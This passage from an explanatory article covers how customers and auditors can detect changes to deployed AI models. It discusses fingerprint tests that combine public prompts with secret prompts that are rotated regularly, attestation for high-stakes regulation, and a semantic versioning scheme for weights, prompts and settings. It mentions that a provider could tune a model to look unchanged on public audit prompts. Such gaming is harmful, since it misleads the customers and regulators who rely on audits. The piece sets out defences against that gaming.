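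Ristea and Mavroudis propose a way around that problem for fingerprint-based tests. Auditors would publish some of their test prompts so that anyone could repeat the check. They would keep the other prompts secret and replace them regularly. The secret prompts would still reveal a difference if a provider had adjusted its model to look unchanged on the public ones. For high-stakes regulatory decisions, where a provider may have a reason to conceal a change, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation because it gives customers an identifier they can verify.

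Others have suggested adapting semantic versioning, the numbering system that many software libraries use. In a version number such as 2.4.1, the first number changes when an update may break existing programs, the second when it adds features, and the third when it fixes bugs. According to tianpan.co, an AI company can't credibly make the same promise, because it can't show that a "minor" update won't break somebody's product. The numbers could instead record what the company changed, with the first for weights, the second for prompts and filters, and the third for settings and serving software. Customers would still have to test whether the change mattered, but they would know when to test and where to look first.
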